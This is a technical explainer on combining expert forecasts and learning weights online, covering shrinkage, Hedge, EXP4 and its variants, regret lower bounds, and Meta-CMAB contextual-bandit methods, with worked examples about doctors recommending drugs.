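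The main explanation is estimation error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises an analysis by Smith and Wallis, who showed that if the best weights are close to equal, the simple average can beat weights estimated from data, because the estimates may be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

A rough calculation gives the number of rounds the coordinator needs before estimated weights beat equal ones. Suppose the coordinator picks the weights that would have minimised the squared error over the last T rounds. If the errors are normally distributed and the experts don't change, estimating the weights raises the expected error above the optimum by a fraction (N − 1)/(T − N). For the five very unequal experts, equal weights have an error 37 percent above the optimum, so estimated weights are better after about 16 rounds. If the experts' errors are instead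 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, equal weights are only half a percent worse than the best ones, and estimated weights need about 800 rounds to catch up. If every pair of these experts also has an error covariance of 0.1, and each expert's own error rises by 0.1 as a result, estimated weights need about 2,800 rounds.

Shared errors thus make it harder to learn weights for experts of similar quality, even though they make it easier to rank two experts. The shared part of the error adds noise to every combined forecast, which makes different sets of weights hard to tell apart, while the possible gain from better weights stays the same.

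Besides estimation error, another explanation in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* is that the world may change, so that weights fitted to old data no longer suit the present. *Forecast combinations* describes research that treats the weights as random. In that case, a combination of unbiased forecasts can be biased and can vary more than a simple average.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) examines forecasts from statistical models that researchers fitted to limited data. Uncertainty in those models can hide even large differences between two sets of weights, so a test may miss a real advantage. A study in which estimated weights do not beat equal ones is therefore weak evidence that no better weights exist.

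### Shrinking the weights

The coordinator doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Applied to weights, shrinkage means taking a mixture, with a share s of the estimated weights and 1 − s of the equal ones. Let G be the amount by which the error of equal weights exceeds the optimum, and V the amount by which the error of estimated weights does. If the estimated weights are right on average, the mixture's excess error is

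(1 − s)²G + s²V

This is smallest when s = G/(G + V), where it equals GV/(G + V), which is less than either G or V. For the five very unequal experts after 16 rounds, G and V are both about 0.032, so an even mixture halves the excess and reduces the total error from 0.12 with either set of weights alone to about 0.104. For the five similar experts after 100 rounds, s is only 0.11, so the coordinator should stay close to equal weights. Nobody knows G in advance, but the calculation suggests starting near equal weights by default and moving away from them as the record grows, faster if the experts turn out to differ widely.

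Abels and colleagues suggest the same starting point for a learner who is sure that every expert is better than random. The learner can set its prior beliefs about the weights so that it acts like a simple average at first, then make the weights unequal as outcomes come in. They also recommend *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights, when the panel contains similar experts. Without the penalty, two doctors who nearly always agree could receive weights of 5 and −4.5 because of a few chance differences between them. The usual penalty pulls weights towards zero, so a coordinator who wants to pull them towards equality has to penalise each weight's distance from 1/N instead.

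A cruder method is to drop the weakest experts and average the rest. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* cites work by Winkler and Clemen in which averaging only the high performers reduced the forecasting error. The coordinator uses the record only to decide whom to keep, which takes less data than estimating a full set of weights. With a short record, though, the coordinator could still drop a good doctor who has been unlucky.

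## Learning to follow the best expert

The weights in the last section came from a record the coordinator already had, and they work well only if the experts keep performing as before. The methods in this section start without a record and revise the weights after every round. Their guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent picks to make the learner perform badly.

A guarantee this strong is possible only against a modest benchmark. Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, show that no learner can do nearly as well as the optimal policy on every sequence. An opponent who knows the learner's probabilities can put the only good outcome on the arm the learner is least likely to choose. With four arms, the learner then fails in at least three quarters of the rounds on average, while the optimal policy never fails. A learner can, however, approach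 the performance of the best single expert in hindsight on every sequence.

### Weighted majority

Suppose first that each question has two options and that one expert is never wrong. The coordinator can follow the majority view among the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Each time that majority is wrong, the coordinator discards at least half of the remaining experts, so with 32 experts the coordinator makes at most five mistakes. The rule stops working once every expert has made a mistake, which happens quickly on most panels.

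The *weighted majority* algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth penalises experts for their mistakes instead of dismissing them. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner follows the side with the larger total weight. After each round, the learner multiplies each wrong expert's weight by 1 − η, where η, the *learning rate*, is a number between 0 and 1. An expert who has made m mistakes therefore has a weight of (1 − η)^m.

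Here are four rounds with the small panel and η = 0.5. Real applications use a much smaller η.

| Round | Wrong experts | Their share of the weight | Weighted vote | Weights of A, B, C, D afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | 0.25 | Right | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | B, D | 0.43 | Right | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.25 |
| 3 | A, C | 0.73 | Wrong | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 4 | C, D | 0.43 | Right | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |

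A plain vote would have tied in rounds 2, 3 and 4. The weighted vote breaks these ties in favour of the experts with better records. This gives the correct answer in rounds 2 and 4 but the wrong one in round 3, when the two experts with no earlier mistakes are both wrong.

Over a long run, the weighted vote makes at most slightly more than twice as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term that grows with ln N. No deterministic rule can avoid the factor of two. Suppose one expert always says X, another always says Y, and an opponent who can predict the learner's vote makes whichever option the learner rejects the right one. The learner is then always wrong, although one of the two experts is right in at least half of the rounds.

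### Hedge and why it works

*Hedge*, also known as randomised weighted majority, keeps the same weights but follows one expert drawn at random, with probability proportional to weight. An opponent can know the probabilities but must fix the outcome before the draw, so the trick with X and Y no longer works. In the four rounds above, Hedge would make 1.83 mistakes on average, while A and B make one each. This average is the sum, over the four rounds, of the share of weight on the experts who were wrong.

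The proof that Hedge works tracks the total weight W. Let F(t) be the share of the weight on wrong experts in round t, which is also the learner's probability of a mistake. The learner removes a fraction η of that share, so

W after the round = W before the round × (1 − ηF(t))

In the table the total falls from 4 to 3.5, 2.75, 1.75 and 1.375, and it falls most in round 3, when the learner was most likely to be wrong. The learner therefore cannot have many expected mistakes without using up most of the weight. But if the best expert makes L mistakes, that expert alone still has a weight of (1 − η)^L, and the total cannot be lower than this:

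(1 − η)^L ≤ N × (1 − ηF(1)) × … × (1 − ηF(T))

Blum and Mansour take logarithms of both sides and apply two standard inequalities, ln(1 − z) ≤ −z and, for z up to one half, −ln(1 − z) ≤ z + z². This gives

Expected mistakes ≤ (1 + η)L + (ln N)/η

The regret is therefore at most ηL + (ln N)/η. A large η makes the learner overreact to each mistake, and a small η makes it slow to learn. Since L is at most T, setting η to √(ln N / T) gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln N).

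Over 1,000 rounds, the bound is 74 mistakes with four experts and 118 with 32, so consulting eight times as many experts raises it by less than 60 percent. With four experts, the bound falls to 33 if the best expert is wrong in only 200 of the 1,000 rounds and the learner sets η accordingly. A learner who does not know T can guess it, then double the guess and restart whenever the series runs longer than guessed, which raises the regret only by a constant factor.

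A simpler method is to follow whichever expert has the best record so far. Blum and Mansour prove that this can lead to N times as many mistakes as the best expert makes, plus N − 1. That happens only on unfavourable sequences. If every expert has a stable accuracy and the learner sees all the outcomes, this method also keeps regret to about the square root of T, apart from a logarithmic factor. A coordinator who is confident that neither the doctors nor the patients will change therefore gains little from Hedge.

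### How close Hedge comes to the best possible

The example of experts who predict by tossing coins shows that regret of order √T is unavoidable. With very many experts, a learner also can't be sure of beating chance in the early rounds. Blum and Mansour construct a case with fewer than log₂N rounds in which one expert is right in every round, yet every learner is wrong half the time. With 1,024 experts, this can happen for the first nine rounds.

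In *A Differential Equations Approach to Optimizing Regret Trade-offs*, Andoni and Panigrahy (2013) give the exact lowest possible regret for two experts as √(2T/π), when a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. Counted in right answers, this is half as much, or about 40 after 10,000 rounds. The simple proof for Hedge allows 167, so much of that bound comes from looseness in the proof. Andoni and Panigrahy also study payoffs that give recent rounds more weight, and find a rule with about 10 percent less regret than weighted majority.

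The game between the learner and an opponent who controls the experts gets harder as the panel grows. One natural strategy for the opponent is to rank the experts by their current totals and let either the odd or the even ranks gain, each with probability one half. Gravin, Peres and Sivan conjectured that this was asymptotically the best strategy for any number of experts. It is the best for up to four, but Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, prove that with six or more no single strategy based on rank order is always best. They also show that, in a game that ends at a random time, the regret guarantee for exponential weights (a version of Hedge that multiplies weights by e^(−η)) exceeds the exact optimum by only about 13 percent when the panel is very large. With five experts, it is 46 percent above the optimum according to their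 formulas.

### Treating each expert as an arm

Under bandit feedback, the learner sees the outcome of only one arm each round, so it cannot score every expert. One solution, which Abels and colleagues call *Meta-MAB*, is to treat each expert as an arm in a larger bandit problem. The coordinator picks one doctor, follows that doctor's advice and updates the estimate for that doctor alone. This method needs only one consultation per patient and gives a readable estimate of each doctor's quality.

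However, Meta-MAB wastes information. If five doctors recommended drug X and the patient recovers, the outcome is evidence about all five, but Meta-MAB credits only the one the coordinator followed. With 32 doctors, 320 patients give each doctor ten trials on average. *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) gives a regret bound of √(TN) for a bandit algorithm run over the experts. This bound grows with the number of experts as √N, much faster than the √(ln N) in Hedge's bound.

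### EXP4

Auer and colleagues published EXP4 in 2002 to make use of the shared evidence. When each expert names one arm, a round works as follows:

1. The learner turns the experts' weights into probabilities, as in Hedge.
2. For each arm, the learner adds up the probabilities of the experts who recommend it. The sum is the probability of choosing that arm.
3. The learner draws an arm and records its loss, which is 1 minus the reward.
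4. The learner divides this loss by the probability of the arm. Every expert who recommended the arm gets the result as an estimated loss, and all the others get zero.
5. The learner multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × estimated loss).

The division in step 4, called *importance weighting*, corrects for how rarely the learner tries some arms, and it works the same way for rewards. Suppose four doctors have equal weights. A and B recommend drug X, C recommends Y and D recommends Z, so the coordinator chooses Y with probability 0.25. If Y would fail, C's true loss is 1. The estimated loss is 4 in the quarter of draws that pick Y and 0 in the rest, so it averages 1 even though it is wrong in every draw.

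Because the estimates are so erratic, EXP4 has more regret than Hedge. For exponential weights, the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + (η/2) × (sum over rounds of the expected weighted average of the squared estimates)

Suppose the learner chooses some arm with probability q. The experts who recommended that arm hold a share q of the weight, and each has an estimated loss of at most 1/q if the learner draws it. The weighted average of the squares is then at most q × (1/q)² = 1/q. Since this happens with probability q, the arm adds at most 1 to the expected value, and K arms add at most K. The regret is therefore at most (ln N)/η + ηTK/2, and the best choice of η brings this to

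√(2TK ln N)

This bound contains the number of arms K where one might expect the number of experts, because the learner can use one outcome to evaluate every expert who recommended that arm. If the learner sees every arm's outcome, the same calculation gives √(2T ln N).

| Rounds | Regret bound per round, full feedback | Regret bound per round, EXP4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.17 |
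| 10,000 | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| 100,000 | 0.0083 | 0.017 |

These values are for four arms and 32 experts. At 10,000 rounds, EXP4's bound is informative. At 100 rounds, if the best expert is right 80 percent of the time, the bound guarantees only that the learner is right 27 percent of the time. When exactly one of the four arms is right, picking at random would be right 25 percent of the time, so the theorem offers almost no assurance to a clinic that sees 100 such patients. EXP4 may still do much better than the bound, because the bound must hold for the worst possible sequence.

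The advantage over treating experts as arms also grows with the size of the panel. With 32 experts and four arms, the two bounds are nearly equal after 10,000 rounds, at 0.057 per round when experts are treated as arms and 0.053 otherwise. With 1,000 experts, they are 0.32 and 0.074.

When experts nearly agree, the learner loses little by following the wrong one, so tighter bounds than these hold. Eldowa and colleagues analyse experts who recommend each arm with a fixed, known probability. For each arm, they take the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the experts give it, and they replace K in the bound with the sum of these gaps. If two experts choose between X and Y, and one recommends X 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent, the sum is 0.2 instead of 2, and the bound over 10,000 rounds falls from 167 to 53.

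### Variance control in EXP4-IX

EXP4's bound describes the average over many runs, and a single run can do much worse. Suppose the learner picks an arm that it had only a 0.01 probability of choosing, and the arm fails. Its estimated loss is 100. With η = 0.1, every expert who recommended that arm keeps less than a twenty-thousandth of their weight, perhaps because of one unlucky patient.

Neu's variant from 2015, EXP4-IX, adds a small constant γ to the probability before dividing:

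Estimated loss = loss / (probability of the arm + γ)

With γ = 0.05, the estimate in the example falls from 100 to about 17, and the experts keep 19 percent of their weight. An arm chosen half the time is barely affected, since its estimate changes from 2 to 1.82. Using γ biases the estimates downward, especially for arms the learner rarely tries. These arms look slightly better than they are, so the learner is more likely to try them again. This effect is called *implicit exploration*, the "IX" in EXP4-IX. The smaller variance allows a guarantee that holds with high probability in a single run. Abels and colleagues chose EXP4-IX to represent the best existing methods in the tests that a later section describes.

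### The history of the rate

After 2002, theorists wanted to know whether any algorithm could improve on EXP4's rate of √(TK log N). In *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*, Kale (2013) studied a different problem, in which the learner may consult only M of the N experts in each round. When the learner consults all N, Kale's method lowers the rate to √(TK log(N/K)).

The gain is mostly theoretical. It is largest when there are as many experts as arms, so that log(N/K) vanishes. Even then Kale's explicit bound, 4√(KT ln(8N/K)), is lower than EXP4's only with more than 16.8 million experts. Kale's results on limited advice have more practical use. A simpler version of the method has a regret of at most

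√(2T ln N × min(K, M) × N/M)

With 32 experts, four arms (treatments) and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 0.15 per round whether the learner consults one expert at a time or four. It drops to 0.11 with eight and 0.053 with all 32. On this bound alone, a coordinator therefore has no reason to pay for a second opinion unless the budget covers more opinions than there are treatments. For numerical forecasts, by contrast, Saad and Blanchard found that learning was much faster when the learner saw two experts per round instead of one.

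The best proven lower limit was still well below these rates. Seldin and Lugosi raised it in 2016 to √(TK log N / log K) and conjectured that this was the true rate. In 2024 and 2025 Ito and a group around Cesa-Bianchi proved a lower limit of √(TK log(N/K)), but only for learners who choose an arm without looking at the current round's advice. With 1,000 arms and a million experts, the factor log N / log K in the 2016 limit is 2, while the natural logarithm of N/K in the later one is 6.9.

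*A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, November 2025) removed that restriction. Its lower bound matches Kale's upper bound, refuting the conjecture and settling the rate at √(TK log(N/K)) when there are at least as many experts as arms. With fewer experts than arms, the rate is √(TN). Four doctors choosing among ten drugs are in the second case, where treating each doctor as an arm achieves the best possible rate.

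### The proof with batches of experts

Chase and colleagues build a problem that is hard because it consists of many separate small problems. Suppose there are eight arms and 400 experts. The opponent splits the arms into four pairs and gives each pair a batch of 100 experts, who recommend only arms from that pair. In every round, exactly one arm of each pair is right. Almost all the experts choose between their two arms by tossing a coin, but one batch may contain a special expert who is right with probability ½ + ε.

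A learner with low regret must follow the special expert most of the time, so it must have found the right batch early. Within a batch, the learner gets full feedback, because when one arm fails, the learner knows its partner was right. Finding the special expert still takes time, because the luckiest of 100 experts who guess at random can look as good as a special expert. With n experts in a batch, the learner needs about (ln n)/ε² rounds to tell whether one of them is special. If ε is 0.1 and n is 100, that is about 460 rounds, ignoring constants.

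Choosing an arm from one pair gives no information about the other pairs, so the learner must search the batches one by one. The search takes about K/2 times (ln n)/ε² rounds, or 1,840 in the example. The opponent sets ε to about √(K ln n / T), just small enough for the search to take longer than the series. The learner never finds the special expert and loses about ε per round, or √(TK ln n) in total. This is the rate in the theorem, since n is roughly 2N/K.

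The learner sees all 400 recommendations in every round, which could give it a shortcut. Chase and colleagues block this with an opponent who reacts to the learner's choices. The experts in a batch repeat their old advice until the learner chooses one of their arms, and only then toss new coins. The theorem therefore applies to experts whose advice may depend on the learner's past choices. Chase and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that it also holds when all advice and outcomes are fixed in advance. The constant in their proof is 1/100,000, so the result shows how regret grows but not how large it will be for a real panel.

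### Falling behind the average expert

Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) point out in *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average* that small regret to the best expert doesn't fully guarantee reasonable performance. Suppose two experts take turns being right, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. Each is right half the time, and so is a coordinator who follows one of them at random.

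A learner using Hedge does worse than that, because after each odd round it shifts a little weight to the expert who has just succeeded and is about to fail. Over 10,000 rounds with the usual η, it gets 4,990 answers right on average, while every expert gets 5,000. The loss is small, but it grows like the square root of the number of rounds, and choosing an expert at random would have avoided it.

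Even-Dar and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to every algorithm whose weights on two experts depend only on the difference between their totals, including Hedge. On the worst sequences for such an algorithm, its regret to the best expert multiplied by its regret to the average is at least of order T.

The argument uses two sequences. In the first, one expert is right in every round and the other never is. Suppose the learner takes ρ rounds to raise the better expert's probability from one half to two thirds. It loses at least a third of a right answer in each of those rounds, so at least ρ/3 in total. At least one of those rounds must raise the probability by 1/(6ρ) or more. In the second sequence, the opponent brings the learner to exactly that point and then makes the experts take turns being right. The learner now loses 1/(6ρ) in every two rounds, or nearly T/(12ρ) overall,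 while the experts finish level. The product of ρ/3 and T/(12ρ) is T/36 whatever ρ is, so learning faster lowers the first bound but raises the second.

A smaller learning rate moves Hedge along this frontier, lowering its bound on regret to the experts' average but raising its bound on regret to the best expert. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, reducing the rate can lower the first bound from 100 to 10 while raising the second from 169 to 1,690.

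### Phased Aggression

Even-Dar and colleagues also designed an algorithm, *Phased Aggression*, that gets past the frontier. Let R be a bound on the regret of a standard method such as Hedge. The learner starts by putting only 1/R of its weight on Hedge and the rest on the plain average. Whenever the best expert gets 2R ahead of the average in the current phase, the learner doubles Hedge's share, restarts Hedge from equal weights and begins a new phase.

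In the first phase the learner can fall at most 1 right answer behind the average expert, because Hedge can fall at most R behind and has a share of only 1/R. In the second phase the learner can fall at most 2 behind, in the third at most 4, and so on. But a phase ends only when some expert is far ahead of the average expert, and by then Hedge has gained a lead of at least R over the average expert too. After three completed phases the learner is therefore at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 ahead, and in the fourth it can lose at most 8. The learner is never more than 1 right answer behind the average expert, and its regret to the best expert is at most 2R(log₂R + 1).

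With two experts and 10,000 rounds, R is 167 and the bound on regret to the best expert is about 2,800. That is large compared with the loss the guarantee protects against, which was only 10 in the example. The guarantee makes more sense in very long series, or when the coordinator already uses the average and must not do worse than it. The same guarantee holds for any fixed weighting of the experts, so a hospital could use its current weighting in place of the average.

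Even-Dar and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret to the best expert is of order √T must also have regret of order √T to the average on some sequence. They left open how much extra regret to the best expert is needed to avoid this.

Kapralov and Panigrahy (2018) answered that question in *Prediction strategies without loss*. For any Z below 1/e, their method has regret of order √(T log(N/Z)) to the best expert and Z√T to one strategy chosen beforehand, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the chosen strategy is the average of the experts, setting Z to 1/√T keeps the regret to it at a constant and raises the regret to the best expert only to order √(T log(NT)). For two experts, 10,000 rounds and a regret to the average of at most one right answer, their explicit bound on regret to the best expert is about 1,500, roughly half the bound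 for Phased Aggression.

Kapralov and Panigrahy's method gives recent rounds more weight than old ones and barely reacts to small differences between experts. They show that this kind of discounting is necessary, since a rule based only on the difference in totals cannot keep its losses small. Their version for bandit feedback has almost no loss relative to the average arm, but its regret relative to the best arm grows like T^(2/3), faster than √T.

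### Regret to a top fraction of the experts

On a large panel the best expert in hindsight may owe that position to luck, and a coordinator might be content to match, say, the top tenth. Researchers call this *quantile regret*. The proof for Hedge needs only one change to cover it. Suppose a fraction f of the N experts make at most L mistakes each. Their combined weight at the end is at least fN(1 − η)^L, where the original proof counted only the weight of the single best expert. The ln N in the bound then becomes ln(1/f), and with a suitable η the regret to this group is at most

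2√(T ln(1/f))

After 1,000 rounds, the bound on regret to the top tenth of experts is 96, whether the panel has 100 members or a million. The bound on regret to the single best expert is 166 with 1,000 experts and 235 with a million. Copies do no harm under this formula. If half of a panel of 32 copies its best member, the coordinator can set f to one half, and the bound is less than half of what it would be with one good expert among 32.

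Setting η this way requires the coordinator to choose the fraction f in advance. The NormalHedge algorithm, which Andoni and Panigrahy cite for its strong guarantees against a top fraction of experts, avoids this by covering all fractions at once.

A coordinator with some prior knowledge can get a similar benefit from unequal starting weights. As Even-Dar and colleagues note, the relevant term for an expert with a starting share s is ln(1/s). On a panel of 32, giving one trusted doctor half the initial weight reduces that doctor's term from 3.47 to 0.69. Sharing the other half equally among the remaining 31 raises their terms only to 4.13, so misplaced trust does little harm.

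### When the best expert is poor

All these guarantees are relative to the experts on the panel. This is Abels and colleagues' main criticism of Meta-MAB and EXP4-IX, which cannot outperform the best expert when each choice follows one expert's advice.

Following one expert at a time can be much less accurate than combining their votes when experts are weak but independent. Suppose 31 doctors are each right 55 percent of the time on two-option cases. A learner using Hedge follows one doctor at a time, so it is also right 55 percent of the time and has no regret relative to the best doctor's true accuracy. A plain majority vote is right about 71 percent of the time. Weighted majority with a small η would do about as well, because it counts every doctor's opinion in each round, but its guarantee against a hostile sequence is weaker than Hedge's.

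The coordinator could also add the majority vote to the panel as a 32nd expert. The best expert is then right 71 percent of the time, and Hedge's regret bound barely changes, since ln N rises from 3.43 to 3.47. But adding a combination helps only if the coordinator has already thought of a good one. If the best weights are unequal and unknown, no expert on the list represents them, and a method that follows one expert at a time cannot find them.

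## Learning a weighted combination while deciding

Abels and colleagues learn unequal weights for the experts while making decisions, so a new panel needs no track record. Their method, *Meta-CMAB*, treats the experts' scores for an arm as that arm's features and uses a bandit algorithm to learn how those features relate to rewards. It is named after the *contextual multi-armed bandit* (CMAB), in which the learner sees some features of every arm before choosing.

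Meta-CMAB is a contextual bandit that uses the experts' scores for an arm as that arm's features. An ordinary contextual bandit choosing between drugs might instead use the dose and the patient's age. If four doctors score drug X at 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, those four numbers are X's features in that round, and drug Y has four of its own. The learner assumes that a fixed rule turns an arm's scores into its expected reward, and it learns that rule from outcomes. Its benchmark is therefore the best combination of the experts instead of the best single expert.

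Abels and colleagues concentrate on the simplest rule, a weighted sum, because people can read the weights. The same weights apply to all arms, so the outcome of drug X also improves the estimates for Y and Z. The weights can be negative, so the learner can count D's advice against the arm D favours.

### Ridge regression step by step

Let s be the column of N scores that the chosen arm received in a past round, and r the reward that followed. The learner keeps two running totals:

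V = λI + (sum over past rounds of s sᵀ)

b = sum over past rounds of r × s

V, the data matrix, has a row and a column for every expert. In each round, the learner multiplies every pair of experts' scores and adds the products to the matching entries. The constant λ is the ridge penalty, which sits on the diagonal and keeps the weights small. The column b adds up each expert's scores, multiplied by the rewards. For an arm with scores x in the current round, the learner then computes

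Weights: θ = V⁻¹b

Estimated reward: xᵀθ, which is each score times its expert's weight, added up

Uncertainty: u = √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

Apart from a constant for the noise in the rewards, u is the standard error of the estimate.

Suppose two doctors each score a drug 1 if they expect it to work and 0 if they don't, and λ is 1. In each of the first 12 rounds, the coordinator gave a drug that both doctors had scored 1, and the drug worked in 10 of them. The diagonal entries of V are then 13, the other two are 12, and both entries of b are 10, so each doctor's weight is 0.4. For the next patient, both doctors back drug X, but only one backs drug Y.

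| Drug | Scores | Estimated reward | Uncertainty u | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 1 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| Y | 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.12 |

The coordinator has seen the doctors agree 12 times but has no evidence about whom to believe when they differ, so u is much larger for Y. More unanimous rounds would hardly reduce u for Y, which never falls below 0.71 however many the coordinator adds.

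LinUCB, a standard rule, adds a constant times u to each estimate and chooses the arm with the highest sum. With a constant of 1 it picks Y, although Y's estimate is half of X's. Because the doctors disagree about Y, its outcome gives them different weights, which the 12 cases where they agreed could not do. If Y fails, the weight of the doctor who backed it falls to 0.26 and the other doctor's rises to 0.53. If Y works, the backer's weight rises to 0.61 and the other's falls to 0.21.

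Abels and colleagues think this kind of exploration suits expert advice well. When doctors who usually agree suddenly differ, or those who usually differ suddenly agree, some of them may have learned something on their own. The learner then has a reason to test the unusual pattern until it becomes familiar.

### Exploring when no weighting fits exactly

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) notes that LinUCB can fail when no weighted sum fits the rewards exactly, unless the learner enlarges the exploration term. The increase must grow with the size of the misfit times the square root of the number of rounds, and a coordinator rarely knows that size.

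Abels and colleagues therefore base their main version, Meta-CMAB (UCB), on an algorithm called Sup-Lin-UCB-Var. In the form that *Improved Algorithms for Misspecified Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives, each round works as follows:

1. The learner starts with all the arms and a threshold of 1/2.
2. It computes the estimates and uncertainties from the past rounds filed under this threshold.
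3. If any arm's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the learner chooses the most uncertain arm and files the outcome under this threshold.
4. Otherwise it drops the arms whose estimates trail the best by more than roughly the threshold, halves the threshold and goes back to step 2.
5. If it gets through the last threshold, it chooses the remaining arm with the highest estimate.

In the example, Y's uncertainty of 0.72 exceeds 1/2, so the learner tries Y. Step 3 uses only uncertainty, so the rewards already recorded under a threshold do not affect which rounds are added to it. This protects the estimates from a bias towards arms that were lucky early on. According to *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026), the closely related SupLinUCB adapts to a misfit of unknown size, but the standard proof requires scores that do not depend on the learner's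 random choices.

Abels and colleagues tried two other ways to explore. The FALCON version fits the same weighted sum and draws an arm at random, giving lower probability to arms whose estimates are further below the best. It ignores u, so in the example it would favour X however little the coordinator knew about disagreements. It also tests whether performance has started to get worse, and if so stops learning and keeps the best model so far. The ILTCB version treats every set of weights as a separate policy and follows a random mixture of them. There are infinitely many sets, and even a coarse grid with ten values for each of 16 weights contains 10¹⁶, so they use an approximation called Online Cover that keeps only a limited number of policies.

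### Two kinds of misspecification

Real experts' scores will rarely allow a perfect fit. Abels and colleagues define one measure of misfit for single experts and one for weightings:

ζ = the smallest, over all experts, of the expert's largest error for any arm in any round

ε = the smallest, over all weightings, of the weighted score's largest error for any arm in any round

By definition, ε never exceeds ζ, but it can be much smaller. Suppose one doctor always scores 0.2 too high and another always 0.2 too low. Then ζ is 0.2, but ε is 0 because equal weights cancel the errors. If both score 0.2 too high, no weighted average of their scores removes the error.

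The table gives the guarantees that Abels and colleagues collect for regret to the optimal policy, leaving out constants and some logarithms.

| Method | Cost of learning | Cost of misfit |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-MAB | √(NT log T) | ζT |
| EXP4-IX | √(KT log N) | ζT |
| Meta-CMAB (UCB) | √(NT log K) | ε√N × T |
| Meta-CMAB (FALCON) | √(KT(N + log T)) | ε√K × T |

Meta-CMAB (UCB) learns one weight for each of the N experts, so its loss from learning grows with √N. The number of arms has little effect because all arms share the same weights. Over 1,000 rounds with 16 experts and four arms, this loss is 0.15 per round, compared with 0.11 for EXP4-IX. With four experts and 64 arms, it is 0.13 for Meta-CMAB (UCB) and 0.30 for EXP4-IX.

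In a long series, the loss per round from learning shrinks towards zero, but the loss from misfit remains. Meta-CMAB (UCB) therefore has a better long-run guarantee than EXP4-IX only if ε√N is smaller than ζ. With 16 experts, ε must be less than a quarter of ζ. The factor √N is needed because small errors in past rounds can line up and distort the estimate for an unfamiliar pattern of scores. The FALCON version has a factor of √K instead, so with four arms ε must be less than half of ζ, however many experts there are.

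This condition is hard to meet. If N experts are equally good and err independently, averaging them divides their typical error by √N. If their largest errors shrink in the same proportion, ε√N equals ζ and the two guarantees are equal. If the errors are positively correlated, averaging helps less and the guarantee for combining is worse. On these bounds alone, a coordinator with a panel of similar doctors would have no long-run reason to use Meta-CMAB (UCB).

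### Why practice can be kinder than the bound

Comparing two upper bounds doesn't show which method will earn more. Both ε and ζ measure the largest single error, which may be much larger than the typical one. Abels and colleagues estimate the difference for 128 arms when the best weighting has an average squared error of 0.01. If the errors are random and well behaved, the largest in a round is about 0.33 at most. If the whole error falls on one arm, it can be 1.13, which is more than the entire range of the rewards.

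More importantly, the learner loses nothing from a wrong estimate as long as the best option still ranks first. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) studies problems in which the error for each option is at most a fraction ρ of the gap between that option and the best one. If ρ is one half, the estimate for a drug that is 0.3 worse than the best may be off by up to 0.15, while the estimate for the best drug must be exact. Under this condition, LinUCB's regret is of order √T/(1 − ρ), with no term proportional to T.

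Other results relax the requirement. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) shows that regret can stop growing if the misfit is small enough compared with the gap between the best arm and the next best. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes problems in which LinUCB's average regret tends to zero even when the fitted values are badly wrong. These results make it plausible that Meta-CMAB will do better than its general bound. A coordinator usually cannot check beforehand whether a panel satisfies any of these conditions, so only tests can show whether Meta-CMAB does better in practice.

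### Learning the best committee

Meta-CMAB gets the most from experts who give scores. When experts only name an option, the learner can instead look for the best voting committee. Liu and Etesami propose two algorithms that estimate each expert's accuracy from past rounds, with a margin of error that shrinks like 1/√t after t rounds.

*Successive expert elimination* starts with the whole panel and gives each expert one vote. When the margins around two experts' accuracies no longer overlap, the algorithm considers removing the weaker expert and everyone ranked below. It first tests whether the remaining experts would gain from keeping the best of this lower group, then the best two, and so on. If none of these would help, it removes the whole group. As a precaution, the test uses the low end of the margins for the experts who would stay and the high end for those who would leave.

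On the small panel, the algorithm drops D first. By Liu and Etesami's formula, D's margin separates from the others' within about 340 rounds of a 10,000-round series, and the other three are more accurate without D. A may take up to 8,500 rounds to separate from B and C. The algorithm then keeps both B and C because A, B and C together do better than A alone, even though A and B together do worse. An algorithm that tested one expert at a time would have dropped B and C.

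The regret bound is of order (N log T)/g², where g is the smallest gap between any two experts' accuracies. The theorem therefore does not cover the small panel, because B and C are equally accurate, even though a tie between two members who both stay on the committee does no harm. The bound is also weak for larger panels. With twenty experts, g is at most 0.053, so after 10,000 rounds the formula gives at least 66,000, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. The proof also involves a second gap, because the learner needs more precise estimates when a group of experts improves the committee only slightly.

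### Weighted votes by integer programming

Liu and Etesami's other algorithm gives the experts unequal votes. Log-odds weights are optimal for independent experts and two equally likely options, but there is no equally simple formula for small panels choosing among more than two options. The learner therefore searches for the best weights with an *integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

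The program has a yes-or-no variable for every set of experts who might be right together, showing whether the set has more than half the total weight. It chooses the weights that give the sets with a majority the highest total probability. In each round, the learner solves this problem with optimistic accuracies (the estimate plus the margin), takes the weighted vote and updates the estimates. The method suits small panels, because nine experts form 512 sets and 20 form more than a million.

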